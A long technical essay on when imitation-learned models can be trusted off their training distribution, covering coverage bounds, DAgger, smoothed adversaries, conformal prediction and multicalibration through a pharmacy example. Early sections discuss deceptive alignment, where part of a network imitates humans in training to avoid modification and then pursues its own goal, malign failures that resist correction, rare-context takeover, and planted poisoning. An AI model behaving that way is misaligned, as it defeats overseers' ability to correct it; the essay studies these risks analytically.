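Christiano also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, perhaps erratically or to an attacker's advantage. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thinks eliminating every benign failure is neither necessary nor possible, but hopes developers can rule out malign ones even in the worst case.

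"Benign" is a confusing word for some of these failures, since it covers both the robot arm that stays still and a pharmacy model that approves a lethal dose because it never learned about the interaction. Whether the failure is benign or malign makes no difference to the patient. The distinction matters more for risks to humanity as a whole, because a competent system with the wrong goal could keep working against people's attempts to correct it, while an incompetent one would probably just keep making mistakes. None of the experiments above produced a clear malign failure. Christiano admits that the boundary can blur. For example, a system that searches hard for the plan that best fits a slightly wrong estimate of people's preferences is both mistaken and competent.

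He also thinks developers who inspect a network's internals are much more likely to detect malign failures than benign ones. Training can only make part of a network competent if that part does something on the training data. A malign failure would therefore have to reuse abilities the network exercises in ordinary contexts, where developers can look for them. This narrows the search, but an imitator of humans needs some ability to plan, because the people it copies make plans.

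### Is a dangerous imitator easy to tell from a human?

Cohen and Hutter argue that malign failure on the largest scale is very unlikely in a pure imitator. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would be easy to tell from any human, but its training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one. They therefore expect anyone who predicts such an outcome to argue for it very rigorously.

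This is a strong argument against behaviour that would show up in training. It is much weaker against behaviour confined to a rare context, because the average divergence weights behaviour there by the context's probability. Suppose an imitator departs drastically from the human, diverging by 10 nats on each of 1,000 actions, but only after reaching a context that occurs in one run in a billion. This adds just 0.00001 nats to the average divergence per run.

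Taking over the world would require many actions in many contexts, but those contexts can still be rare taken together. If a context is the whole history so far, every later context includes the one in which the imitator first departed from human behavior, so all of them together are no more probable than that first one. A real opportunity to seize control of humanity presumably never appears in training, in which case the departure adds nothing to the average error there. Anyone watching would see at once that no human was acting this way, but only after deployment, so a failure can be easy to recognize and still be confined to rare contexts.

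Cohen and Hutter also reply to David Krueger, who suggested that an imitator might mistake some human actions for optimal pursuit of a goal, and then pursue that goal optimally by seizing control. They answer that only a "curiously cumbersome model" would act like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones. This reply appeals to simplicity, so it does not depend on the average. The poisoning study shows that networks do learn cumbersome exceptions when the data contain them, but it does not refute Cohen and Hutter's claim, which is about exceptions that the data do not contain.

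Cohen and Hutter also consider deceptive alignment, in which part of a network has its own goal, imitates humans during training to avoid being changed, and pursues the goal after deployment. Such a network could fit the training data perfectly. They object that nothing in training would lead that part to believe its choices affect a world beyond the computation. They add that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates humans. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part. They are less confident in this last point because it depends on the network's architecture.

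Poisoning experiments give mixed evidence on whether further training removes planted behaviour. In one set of experiments by Souly and colleagues, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it, as one would expect if training erodes unused behaviour. But they cite an earlier finding that planted behaviours are more likely to survive further training in larger models. Neither result involves a goal that arose on its own.

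Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation, and regard long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement as a serious danger. Their argument therefore doesn't cover today's chatbots, which combine both kinds of training. It also doesn't cover less dramatic failures of pure imitators, which a preference for simplicity can even make more likely. In the pharmacy example, the dose is safe for nearly every patient, so the simplest rule is to approve it. The pharmacist makes an exception for a rare combination of drugs, but an imitator that prefers simple rules may leave that exception out.

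## What does coverage of the deployment contexts guarantee?

The average fit holds for the training distribution. The simplest way to extend it to deployment is to assume that deployment does not differ too much from training. Coverage makes this assumption precise by requiring that, for some constant *C*, no context is more than *C* times as likely in deployment as in training.

Write *p*(*x*) for the training probability of a context, *p*′(*x*) for its deployment probability, and KL(*x*) for the divergence in that context. If *p*′(*x*) ≤ *C* · *p*(*x*) for every *x*, then

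Σ *p*′(*x*) · KL(*x*) ≤ *C* · Σ *p*(*x*) · KL(*x*) = *C* · ε.

The proof uses only the fact that a divergence is never negative, so it also works for total variation, squared Hellinger distance and the rate of a harmful action.

If the hospital's specialist ward raises the rare drug combination from 1 in 10,000 requests to 1 in 100, *C* is 100, and an average divergence of 0.001 nats in training becomes at most 0.1 nats in deployment. The bound holds for every deployment distribution with *C* = 100, including one made up entirely of requests that were 1% of training. If all of the imitator's errors fall on those requests, its average divergence in deployment is exactly 0.1 nats, and in 9.5% of cases it could do something the pharmacist never does. So *C* and ε alone can't give a smaller bound.

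If an attacker always sends the rare combination, *C* is 10,000 and the bound becomes 10 nats. An imitator can satisfy that bound and still approve 99.995% of the lethal doses.

### When only a few contexts become much likelier

*C* depends on the single worst context, however rare it is. A weaker condition uses an average instead. Let *r*(*x*) = *p*′(*x*)/*p*(*x*) be the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the training average of (*r* − 1)², which equals the training average of *r*² minus 1. For total variation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

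deployment average of TV = training average of *r* · TV ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(training average of TV²).

Total variation never exceeds 1, so TV² is at most TV, and

deployment average of TV ≤ √[(1 + χ²) · training average of TV].

The last step fails for KL divergence, which has no upper limit.

In the specialist ward, 1 + χ² is only 1.98, even though the largest ratio is 100, provided the other requests keep their relative proportions. If the average total variation in training is 0.001, the chi-squared bound is 0.044 and the simpler bound is 0.1. If the average is 0.000001, the chi-squared bound is 0.0014 and the simpler bound is 0.0001. In this example, the simpler bound is tighter when the training average is below about 0.0002, because the chi-squared bound shrinks only with the square root of that average.

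The chi-squared version also helps when the largest ratio is infinite. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, give the example of an opponent's input with a little Gaussian noise added, whose ratio to a fixed Gaussian may be unbounded. Or suppose patients' weights follow a bell curve and the ward's patients are one standard deviation heavier on average. The ratio grows without limit among the heaviest patients, yet 1 + χ² is only about 2.7. The chi-squared version doesn't help with the attacker who always sends the rare combination. In that case 1 + χ² is 10,000, the same as the largest ratio, and the bound on total variation is 3.2, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1.

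### An adversary who cannot aim precisely

The smoothed adversary is a case between random inputs and an attacker who writes every request. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) study an adversary who picks a new distribution of inputs in each round, after seeing the earlier inputs and the learner's decisions. The input is then drawn at random from that distribution. The adversary may not make any input more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a base distribution. If the base is the training distribution, 1/σ is *C*.

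At σ = 1, the inputs are random. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024) points out that the opponent becomes free to choose any single input as σ approaches zero. An advertiser who can make some requests up to 100 times more common, but can't write any of them, has σ = 0.01.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that such an opponent has little more power than someone who picks from a random sample. If we draw *k* inputs from the base distribution, we can treat the opponent's input as one of them with probability at least 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*. Reaching 99% takes about 460 inputs at σ = 0.01 and about 46,000 at σ = 0.0001.

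This limit can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable. Suppose the pharmacist approves every dose below some cutoff, and a learner has to find the cutoff from the pharmacist's decisions. An opponent who chooses each dose exactly can always pick one from the range where the learner is still uncertain, and that range never runs out. A smoothed opponent can't do this indefinitely, because a range with base probability *w* receives at most *w*/σ of the requests. *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* (Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty, 2023) measures failure by regret, the learner's total log-loss minus that of the best rule in hindsight. For cutoffs, regret over *T* rounds grows like log *T* on random inputs and like *T* on chosen ones. Against a smoothed opponent it grows only like *d* · log(*T*/σ), where *d* measures the rules' complexity.

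That result assumes that the learner knows the base distribution. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) drops this assumption but requires realizability. Regret is then the expected KL divergence from the human, summed over all rounds. With *N* hypotheses, the bound is about √(*T* · ln *N*/σ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over 100,000 requests, lowering σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bound for a known base by about 29% and the bound for an unknown base tenfold.

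Some of that loss is unavoidable. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) constructs opponents who make any learner err in at least 1 round in 24, for up to about 4*d*/σ rounds. With *d* = 1 and σ = 0.0001, that is 40,000 rounds, or 200 days at the pharmacy. A hospital with a large archive of requests would probably do better, since it could sample from the base distribution even if the archive lacked the pharmacist's replies.

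All these results concern a learner that sees the human's answer after each round and keeps learning, whereas the *C* · ε bound applies to a finished model. They also limit the total error over many rounds, so they don't rule out a lethal approval on the first day.

### Where the shift comes from

The imitator's own actions can lead it into new contexts, as when it asks the doctor an odd question and gets an odd answer. The environment can also change, as when the hospital opens a ward, or a person can choose the inputs. A developer can study the shift caused by the imitator's actions before release, by running the imitator in the environment where the human worked. The new ward's requests are harder to study before it opens, but they don't adapt to the imitator's weaknesses. An attacker looks for those weaknesses and can move to another when the developer fixes one.

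Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, analyse shift caused by the imitator. In their example, a self-driving car learns that a driver who is braking usually goes on braking. After one mistaken touch of the brake, the car keeps braking and ends up in situations that the driver never reached. If the imitator disagrees with the human at a given rate in the human's contexts, its extra cost over *T* steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, is no more than

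the smaller of *T* · *C* · *u* · (error rate) and *T*² · (error rate).

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the first expression is 0.5 if *C* = 5 and *u* = 1, and the second is 10.

When the imitator can represent the human's behaviour (realizability), enough data can drive the error rate to zero and the ratio *C* doesn't matter. Spencer and colleagues found that several popular benchmarks were this easy, and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. In the hardest case, the imitator can't represent the human's behaviour and also reaches states the human never visits, which make *C* infinite. Spencer and colleagues argue that the developer then needs more input from the human.

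### Asking the human about the imitator's own contexts

The standard way to do this is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. The human performs the task, and the developer trains a first imitator on the record.
2. The imitator performs the task, and the developer records every context it reaches.
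3. The human states what they would have done in each of those contexts.
4. The developer adds the answers to the data and trains a new imitator on everything collected so far.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the imitator that does best in validation.

In early rounds the human may take some of the actions, so that a poor imitator doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

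DAgger replaces the *T*² bound with *u* · *T* · (error rate), plus a constant, where the error rate is measured in the imitators' own contexts. The key step in the proof starts with a run by the imitator and hands control to the human one step earlier each time, until the human controls the whole run. Each change accounts for at most *u* of the difference in cost, and only if the two would have acted differently at that step. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and *u* = 1, the main term falls from 10 to 0.1. But the new bound uses the error rate of the best single hypothesis on all the collected data, which may be high if the hypotheses can't represent the human well.

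The bound is useful only if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that *u* is small compared with *T*. If the pharmacist can clear up a badly worded question in one more message, *u* is small. If the imitator approves a lethal dose and a nurse gives it, the pharmacist can't undo the harm by taking over. Counting disagreements doesn't capture this difference, because *u* is then never more than 1. A developer worried about lethal approvals has to use a measure that reflects the harm, which makes *u* as large as the harm.

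Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, using about 1,000 images per round. More laps of human driving did not help an ordinary imitator, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary imitator often got stuck right against an obstacle because its training data did not include that position. The DAgger imitator encountered the position in later rounds and learned to escape.

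Neither game shows an advantage to asking the human during training when the model can represent the demonstrator perfectly, a condition called realizability. Under realizability, the log-loss theorem already covers contexts caused by the imitator's own actions, and Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, asking the human during training can't improve on log-loss behaviour cloning. DAgger also doesn't make rare requests arrive more often. Twenty rounds of 1,000 ordinary pharmacy requests would include the dangerous combination about twice.

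### Humans who make slips

Asking the human becomes much more useful if they occasionally make random slips and the developer wants to match their careful behaviour. Sriraman and colleagues showed that records alone may then be hopeless for long tasks, and coverage helps explain why. Suppose the human has a 5% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps. Only 0.6% of recorded runs contain no slip. A run without slips can therefore be 169 times more likely under a careful demonstrator than in the records, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps.

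On-policy distillation avoids the growth. A student model produces a run, and a teacher, usually another model, supplies its choice at every step, much as in DAgger. The teacher's slips therefore don't determine which contexts come next. Sriraman and colleagues bound the student's distance from the careful teacher by a multiple of a distance that training can reduce. For a deterministic teacher with 5% noise and 100 steps, the multiple is about 200 with recorded runs and about 1.2 with the student's own runs, up to constant factors. For teachers who act partly at random, the figure of 1.2 also requires that the noise not greatly favour actions that the careful teacher and the student seldom take. Without that condition, the multiple still grows only polynomially with the length of the run.

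The theoretical algorithm NAIL keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses and raises the weight of those that best predict the teacher's answers. Using it requires knowing how often slips occur and what they look like. A variant doesn't require this knowledge if the careful teacher is deterministic and the slips are spread over many different actions.

Sriraman and colleagues also trained small language models with a practical version of NAIL. In one task the model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and show its working. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of slipping at each token, and after the first slip all its remaining tokens were random. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions. When the teacher made no slips, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest.

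On school mathematics problems, the researchers made the teacher so random that it solved none of them. Only one version of NAIL still taught the student to solve some of the problems. That version minimises the reversed divergence, from the student to the teacher, so it works only if the developer can read the teacher's probabilities.

### Records that misrepresent the human's contexts

A developer who has only an archive can't ask anyone, and the archive may contain the human's contexts in the wrong proportions. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can mislead. In its example, the expert moves from a starting state to a good state and stays there. With some probability, the imitator goes wrong at the start, lands in a bad state and disagrees with the expert at every later step.

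Suppose a task has 100 steps and the imitator has a 10% chance of going wrong at the start, so that it loses 10 of the 100 available points on average. In the expert's own runs, the start makes up 1% of the steps, so the measured error rate is 0.1%, and the *T*² bound correctly gives 10. Now suppose the archive has lost most of the opening steps, and the start makes up only 1 in 10,000 of the remaining steps. The measured error rate drops to 0.001%, and the same formula gives 0.1, although the imitator still loses 10 points on average. Removing more of the opening steps can make the measured error rate arbitrarily small.

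DrilDICE trains the imitator against a worst-case reweighting of the archive. It gives more weight to records where the imitator does badly and to records that lead to them. The reweighted contexts must occur in proportions that some way of acting could produce, given where runs start and how actions change the state. A penalty also keeps those proportions close to the archive's. Without these limits, the worst case would put all the weight on a single state. The developer alternates between choosing the weights and retraining the imitator.

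Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE in a maze of four rooms, after changing the records so that one room or one type of move made up 40% of them. DrilDICE had the highest average score in all eight settings. When the third room was over-represented, DrilDICE averaged 95.0 and behaviour cloning 88.5, on a scale where the expert scores 100. Over the worst quarter of runs, DrilDICE averaged 80 and behaviour cloning 55. However, a method that does the opposite of DrilDICE, by favouring records with small errors, came within 1.2 points of it in every setting. The maze results are therefore weak evidence for worst-case weighting in particular.

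The tests on three simulated robots are stronger evidence. When the researchers changed the mix of states or actions, DrilDICE scored best in 17 of 18 settings. On a walking robot with 90% of its records near a typical state, DrilDICE scored 78, behaviour cloning scored 30, and the opposite weighting scored 8. When the researchers kept steps from some parts of a run more often than others, DrilDICE scored best in 11 of 12 settings, but some of its scores were still low. With records mostly from late in the run, it scored 5.7 on the half-cheetah robot, up from 2.4. The researchers repeated each robot test only five times.

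The method needs at least some coverage, because weighting the records can't add a context that has none. In the maze, the researchers ensured this by including at least one record for every position. They also do not address changed environments. DrilDICE might give more weight to the few recorded requests for the rare drug combination, but it can't supply the pharmacist's answer for a drug that came on the market after the records ended.

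### Can a developer check coverage in advance?

The theorems take *C* as given, but a developer rarely knows it. Ross and colleagues note that in a complex, unknown environment, the only way to sample the imitator's contexts is to run it. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem, because the best corrections for shift need samples from deployment, and those samples depend on the imitator that is still being trained. Their solution is a simulator, which has to be accurate about situations the human never recorded.

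Even a sample from deployment can't establish the largest ratio. Suppose a request has probability one in a million in training and one in a thousand in the ward. *C* is then at least 1,000, but about 90% of samples of 100 ward requests would not include that request.

For free text, *C* can be extremely large. Block and Polyanskiy warn that in high dimensions even a finite ratio may be too large to be meaningful, and long prompts are an extreme case. If deployment makes each token of some 500-token prompt just 10% likelier than in training, the whole prompt becomes about 5 × 10²⁰ times likelier. The chi-squared version is less sensitive to such small shifts. If at every step tokens with half of the training probability become 10% likelier and the rest become 10% less likely, 1 + χ² for the whole prompt is only about 145. But neither version gives a useful guarantee when someone always sends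 the same prompt. If that prompt has 50 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten in training, *C* and 1 + χ² are both 10⁵⁰.

A developer can get a much smaller *C* by grouping prompts. If the imitator errs equally often on every wording of a request for the same drugs, only the ratio between kinds of request matters, and that ratio is 100 in the ward. The developer could then decline kinds of request that were too rare in training. But the smaller *C* is valid only if no wording makes the imitator behave differently, and an attacker who tries many wordings is looking for one that does.

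## Can more data secure accuracy on every input?

The bounds from coverage fail when someone can choose the exact prompt. A developer might therefore try to make the imitator accurate on every input. More data lowers the average error, and the developer might hope that enough of it would lower the worst error too.

*Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) works out how much data this takes under assumptions that favour the learner. The unknown rule is a neural network whose architecture the learner knows. The learner can use earlier answers to choose each new input, sees the exact output for each, and has unlimited computing time. In the pharmacist example, the learner could ask about any request and would see the exact probability of approval instead of a single yes or no.

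The networks have *d* numerical inputs, each between 0 and 1, and *L* layers with up to 3*d* units each. A unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. No weight is larger than *c*. Suppose a method guarantees an error of at most 1/1024 on every input, for every such network. Berner and colleagues prove that it needs at least

2^*d* · *c*^(*dL*) · (3*d*)^(*d*(*L* − 2))

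samples. With 15 inputs, weights up to 2 and 7 layers, that is about 10^160, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. If only the average squared error has to be small, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with *d*.

An error of 1/1024 is strict for these networks, some of which have outputs in the tens of millions, but that strictness isn't the main reason the bound requires so many samples. If the allowed error rises to 1, the general version of the bound still requires about 10^115.

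### Hiding a spike between samples

The proof relies on functions that are zero everywhere except for a narrow spike, which a small network can produce. For each of the *d* inputs, three units can form a triangle that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within a narrow range. The next layer adds up the *d* triangles, subtracts *d* − 1 and replaces negative results with 0. The output is 1 at the centre of the spike and 0 unless every input lies within its own narrow range. A network like this could model a pharmacist who refuses only one narrow combination of dose, weight and kidney function.

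If we divide the input space into at least twice as many equal cells as there are samples, at least half of the cells contain no sample. If the spike is in one of those cells, every sample returns zero, as it would for a network that is zero everywhere. The learner must give the same answer for both networks, so it is wrong about one of them by at least half the height of the spike.

Choosing each sample based on earlier ones doesn't help, because every sample returns zero and rules out only one more cell. Choosing samples at random doesn't help much either, because at least half the time they miss a spike placed in a random cell.

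The number of cells of a given width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A narrow spike can be tall only if its sides are steep, and each extra layer can multiply the steepness. A deeper network can therefore fit a taller spike into the same cell without exceeding the limit on its weights.

Trained networks show a milder form of the problem. Berner and colleagues trained one on 1,000 random samples of a wavy function with a single input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. They then ran 8,640 experiments in which they trained networks to imitate other networks that had random weights. In the one-input experiments, the worst error seemed to level off as the number of samples rose from 100 to 100,000. In one example they examined closely, the largest errors came from spikes in the target that the samples had missed.

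More information at each sample may not solve this. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) point out in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that a learner who could also see the function's slope at each sample would still miss the spike, because the slope is zero at those points too. They study functions that small ReLU networks can approximate well, and show that the guaranteed worst error falls no faster than roughly *m*^(−1/*d*) with *m* samples and *d* inputs. At that rate, halving the error with 15 inputs takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

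### What the theorem does not rule out

These are worst-case results, which show that for every learning method, the class of functions contains at least one network on which the method does badly. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such networks are typical, and a real pharmacist's rule may be much easier to learn. But a developer who wants a guarantee needs a stronger assumption than that some network of a given size describes the pharmacist's behaviour.

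Other assumptions make the problem easy. Ten exact values determine any polynomial in one variable of degree nine or less, because such a polynomial can't be zero at ten points and spike between them. Similar results hold for polynomials with many variables but few terms. If the developer knew that the pharmacist's approval probability was a polynomial of this kind, they could fit the polynomial and then write it as a network.

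The theorem also applies only to ReLU networks with numerical inputs and does not cover transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Grohs and colleagues say nobody has proved such a gap for smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GeLU. They expect the difficulty to remain if the target must change slowly as well as be easy for a network to approximate, but they leave that question open.

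### If both human and imitator change slowly

A limit on how fast behaviour can change rules out tall, narrow spikes. Suppose moving between inputs *x* and *g* changes the human's distribution by at most *K*ₕ · |*x* − *g*| in total variation, and the imitator's by at most *K*ₘ · |*x* − *g*|, where |*x* − *g*| is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The smallest such *K* is the Lipschitz constant.

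Suppose also that the developer has checked a grid of inputs and found the two distributions within η of each other at every grid point. Let *g* be the grid point nearest to *x*, at a distance of at most *r*. The developer can get from the human's distribution at *x* to the imitator's in three steps: from the human at *x* to the human at *g*, then to the imitator at *g*, and finally to the imitator at *x*. By the triangle inequality, the total distance is no more than the sum of the steps:

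TV(*x*) ≤ *K*ₕ · *r* + η + *K*ₘ · *r* = η + (*K*ₕ + *K*ₘ) · *r*.

This guarantee holds in every context, so an attacker gains nothing by picking a rare input. Smoothness can also help determine when a system should query the human, but here the checks are already finished, and smoothness has to extend their results to every input.

A constant of 1 means that raising the dose by 1% of its range changes the probability of approval by at most one percentage point, which is a gentle slope. If both constants are 1, the developer could get a bound of 0.01 by requiring η = 0.005 and *r* = 0.0025. The grid points can then be 0.005 apart, so there are 200 along each input and 200^*d* in all. The last column below is based on the pharmacist answering one question per grid point, at 200 questions a day.

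| Numerical inputs | Grid points | Time to ask about each point once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 day |
| 2 | 40,000 | 200 days |
| 3 | 8 million | 110 years |
| 5 | 320 billion | 4.4 million years |
| 10 | 10²³ | 10¹⁸ years |

Doubling both constants doubles the number of points along each input, which multiplies the total by 2^*d*. One question per point is also too few if the pharmacist sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 10,000 answers.

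A better method than a grid could need fewer answers, but the number would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With *K*ₕ = 1, a spike 0.02 high fits into a cell 0.04 wide, and there are 25^*d* such cells. A learner with fewer samples than cells can miss the spike and be wrong by at least 0.01. With five inputs, ruling this out takes nearly 10 million exact answers, or 134 years of questions.

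Berner and colleagues use smoothness in the same way to show that their exponential number of samples is roughly sufficient as well as necessary. The limit on the weights gives every network in their class a finite Lipschitz constant, so a learner can sample the target on a grid and use the value at the nearest grid point for any other input. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of samples both grow like (1/error)^*d*, though the constants differ. In the worst case, therefore, knowing that the target is a small network helps little more than knowing how steep it can be.

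The count would fall if real requests varied in only a few independent ways, because the grid would have to cover only those. An attacker could still send requests that vary in other ways.

### How smooth are people and language models?

A pharmacist's behaviour often isn't smooth. If the maximum dose is 40 milligrams, they may approve 40 and refuse 41. Adding one medicine to the list can turn an approval into a refusal, and so can adding the word "not" to a message. These abrupt changes make *K*ₕ very large or infinite, and they often occur at boundaries where a mistake does harm. A developer could place extra grid points only along boundaries that someone has noticed.

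Developers can make the imitator smoother, but this can make it less accurate. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limited the weights of language models throughout training and calculated an upper bound on each model's Lipschitz constant. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same size. Relaxing the limits until the accuracy matched raised the bound to 10^264. Standard self-attention, a central part of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

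The real constant of the more accurate model is probably far below 10^264, because the calculation combines the worst case of every component. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the more accurate model operates far from the worst case. But a guarantee can only use a proved bound, and a grid based on 10^264 would be useless. Smaller models had lower bounds. One with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

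### Prediction sets that are right on average

Statisticians have found a similar limit for conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure, and whose ranges are right 95% of the time.

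The standard method, split conformal prediction, fits any model to half of the past patients and measures its errors on the other half. If the second half has 99 patients, the method uses the 95th smallest error as the margin on either side of each new prediction. The error for a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gives wide ranges.

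Because the guarantee is an average, the range could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they make up only 5% of the population. The doctor would like a range that is right 95% of the time for each combination of age, symptoms and family history.

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 had already proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. A method that did would give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability. The reason is much the same as for the spike. If inputs are continuous, no past patient matches the new one exactly, so the data cannot rule out a sudden change at that point. For the pharmacist's replies, the closest equivalent to an infinite range is a set that contains both "approve" and "withhold".

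*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) states the same impossibility for continuous inputs. Text is not continuous, so a hospital could in principle guarantee 95% for one exact request by collecting many replies to it, but this doesn't help with long prompts that almost never repeat.

Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that holds for every group of patients making up at least a fraction δ of the population. The coverage bound easily gives such a guarantee, because the density ratio between such a group and the whole population is at most 1/δ. For example, if the range is wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, it is wrong for at most 5% of any group that makes up a tenth of them.

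The 99.5% ranges this method uses can be much wider than 95% ones. But Barber and colleagues prove that, when no single input has positive probability, no method can give the same guarantee with ranges that are shorter on average, except a variant that sometimes outputs an empty range. Without further assumptions, covering every group requires the factor of 1/δ.

For the rare drug combination, δ is 1 in 10,000, so guaranteeing 95% coverage within the group requires 99.9995% coverage overall. Split conformal prediction would need 199,999 held-out records, nearly three years of requests at the pharmacy, before it could give any finite range at that level.

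### Guarantees for a list of groups

The guarantee is easier to achieve if the developer names the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues show that useful ranges are then possible when the groups are simple enough relative to the amount of data, for example when each group is all patients within some distance of a given patient. They measure simplicity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. Groups defined by distance are balls, and balls in *d* dimensions have VC dimension *d* + 1.

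Gibbs and colleagues handle any finite list of groups, which may overlap. Ordinary split conformal prediction uses one margin for everybody. Their method instead fits an amount for each group, and a person's margin is the sum of the amounts for their groups. For each possible answer for a new person, the method repeats the fit with that person and answer included, and keeps the answer if its error is within the resulting margin.

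With a target of 90%, the sets contain the truth at least 90% of the time in every listed group. Under a mild continuity condition, the excess over 90% is at most

(number of groups) / [(*n* + 1) · (probability of the group)],

where *n* is the number of records used to set the margins. With 20 groups and 10,000 records, the excess is at most two percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of requests. For the rare combination the formula gives 20, which is no limit at all, so the sets there may contain every answer. If there are more adjustable amounts than records, the method always outputs every answer. The 90% is also an average over the records that the hospital might have collected, so the records it actually has could do worse.

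Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on predictions of violent crime in American communities, using 650 communities to set the margins. Their method and ordinary split conformal prediction both reached the 90% coverage target overall. When the researchers weighted communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups, only their method still reached that target. It also gave accurate estimates of its coverage in other cases, and showed that its ranges were too narrow for communities with older residents.

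A hospital may care most about requests that the pharmacist would refuse. Whether a request belongs to this group depends on the pharmacist's reply as well as the request itself. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees for overlapping groups to cases like this.

Multicalibration is a related guarantee for predicted probabilities. An imitator is calibrated if, among the requests it approves with probability 80%, the pharmacist approves about 80%. But an imitator that gave every request the pharmacist's average approval rate would also be calibrated. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore require calibration within every group on a long list, such as all groups that a small decision tree can pick out. Their algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from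 the prediction, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more.

In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of samples, the size of the smallest group matters much more than the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the bound, while lowering the smallest group's size from 10% of the population to 0.01% multiplies it by about 32,000. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, unless the list of groups has structure the algorithm can exploit. The researchers note that protecting every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide.

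*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how the number of samples needed depends on the allowed error ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, plain calibration takes about ε^−2 samples, and multicalibration takes about ε^−3 if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For a fixed number of groups, ε^−2 is enough. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that calibrating richer statistics takes more samples, for instance ε^−5 for the mean, variance and skewness together.

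These results weight the error in each group by the group's probability. If ε is 0.001, an imitator can approve every lethal dose and still meet the bound, because the rare combination adds at most 0.0001 to the average error. Keeping the error within that group below 10% requires an ε of 0.00001, which makes ε^−3 equal to 10^15 samples. A hospital that cared only about this group would need far fewer, since about 100 examples would give a standard error of at most five percentage points. Collecting even those would take about 14 years.

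### Rare contexts that the groups miss

A guarantee for a group of requests can also miss a dangerous context within that group. Suppose the hospital lists requests for sedatives as a group, and 1% of them involve the lethal combination. An imitator that gets all of those lethal requests wrong adds only one percentage point to its error rate for the group. The guarantee for the group is still an average, so it doesn't protect against someone who can choose the lethal request.

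The hospital could list every combination of drugs. With 1,000 drugs there are about 166 million combinations of three. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 19, so such a long list would add little to the data required. But if each request involved exactly three drugs, the average combination would make up 6 in a billion requests, and the pharmacy would see it about once in 2,300 years. The list would also miss any danger that depends on something other than the drugs, such as the wording of the request.

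## Can a bound be enforced separately for each prompt?

A developer can change how a finished system chooses its replies so that a bound holds for each prompt, however rare. This avoids having to list groups of requests. The methods in this section compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same reply, so their bounds are relative to those models, not to the human.

### Two models trained on separate records

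Vyas and colleagues call a generative model *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its max-divergence from a "safe" model trained without that work is at most *k* bits. For any prompt, the model is then at most 2^*k* times as likely as the safe model to copy the work.

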